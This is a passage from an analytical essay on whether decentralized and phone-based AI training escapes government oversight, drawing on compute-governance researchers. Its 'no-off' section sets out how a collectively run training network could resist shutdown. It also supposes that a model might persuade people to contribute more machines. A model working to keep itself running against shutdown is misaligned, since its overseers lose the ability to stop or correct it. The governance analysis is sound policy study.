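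*Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare*, an article in Transformer, quotes researchers who think the danger to government oversight is overstated, at least for now. Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study compute governance, say that only about a dozen companies own enough data-center capacity to train a frontier model, even across several sites. Governments could track their chip purchases, and cloud companies could share information about customers who spread their work among providers. Ege Erdil of Epoch AI says the internet is too slow and unreliable for training a frontier model on a network of ordinary computers.

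Their reasoning still holds for frontier models, which no phone can store, but it barely applies to fine-tuning small ones. Phones belong to millions of people, but only a few companies control the software, since nearly all smartphones run Apple's iOS or a version of Google's Android. Regulators outside China would have less influence over the many phones in China that run Android without Google's services.

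*Transformer* also reports that reinforcement learning may be an exception. It requires fewer exchanges between machines, so it may be easier to distribute, although Erdil calls this highly uncertain. Later projects such as INTELLECT-2 and Miahi's run support the idea.

Kryś and colleagues take a position between these two. They think policy discussions confuse distributed training with decentralized training. In distributed training, a central organization trains a model across several distant sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralized training, a community supplies the hardware and no central organization coordinates the work. Kryś and colleagues expect distributed training to strengthen the largest companies, and decentralized training to spread capabilities and make models harder to shut down.

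A phone fleet resembles a community project in that many people own the hardware, but a company coordinates the training, as OpenAI does with its own data centers. The coordinator matters more to a regulator than who owns the hardware, because the regulator can send the company an order.

Kryś and colleagues still expect compute to matter and export controls to remain useful, because large companies can adopt any improvement that volunteers invent and apply it to far more chips. Import AI's Jack Clark agrees that community training is a long way from the frontier, but he can imagine it producing many on-device models. If he is right, controls aimed at the largest models would have little effect on the models on people's phones.

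Milton Mueller, an internet governance scholar, goes further than Ball. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), he regards AI compute as "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general. Apple and Google already have much of that control over phones. A government could use it, but would then be asking two companies to decide what people may compute on their own devices.

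Supporters of decentralization expect benefits that strict regulation might prevent. Kryś and colleagues mention models trained on private data that people would never give to an AI company, and international projects in which each country's data stays in that country. Long hopes that smaller countries could own a share of models they could not afford to build. RAND researchers see a related benefit in training across several data centers. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele (2026), in *Pooling Europe's compute*, consider this approach promising because Europe has too little power at any single site and its chips are scattered.

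The benefit of private data applies even more to phones than to volunteers' graphics cards, because the data is already on the phones. But training on phones does not necessarily bring shared ownership. When a phone maker combines its customers' updates, it chooses what to train and controls the result, so pooling could increase its power.

### The "no-off" problem

A data center's operator can end a training run by cutting the power. Long calls the lack of an equivalent off switch in a collectively run network the "No-Off Problem" and considers it the approach's most significant long-term risk.

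Long envisions a network that splits a large model among its participants and keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold every part. To shut it down, participants would have to leave at about the same time, but each earns money by staying, and new participants could replace those who left. Long adds that a model that can influence people might persuade some of them to contribute more machines.

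Outsiders might still be able to ruin a dangerous training run by joining it and contributing bad gradients. Long suggests this as an emergency measure, but it would stop working if the network gained an efficient and nearly perfect way to check contributions. People might then have to disrupt the network's communication lines instead.

Long nevertheless believes that such networks would reduce risk overall. Their training data and methods would be public, and many people would have to agree to any change. No participant would hold all the weights, so nobody could remove the model's safeguards alone. When he wrote in 2024, no system had all the technical properties this would require. His company also stands to benefit if people accept the argument.

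Shutting down the coordinator stops training on a phone fleet, because the next round cannot begin without it. Stopping people from using the model is much harder, because every phone already holds a complete copy and can run it offline. Long's protection against people removing the safeguards therefore does not apply.

Kryś and colleagues point out that even when anyone can download a model's weights, running a large model for many people usually takes specialized chips in data centers, where governments can intervene. A model small enough to run on a phone does not need those chips. A phone maker could replace its own model in the next system update, and an app developer could do the same in an app update, but neither could recall a copy that someone had already taken off a phone and posted online.
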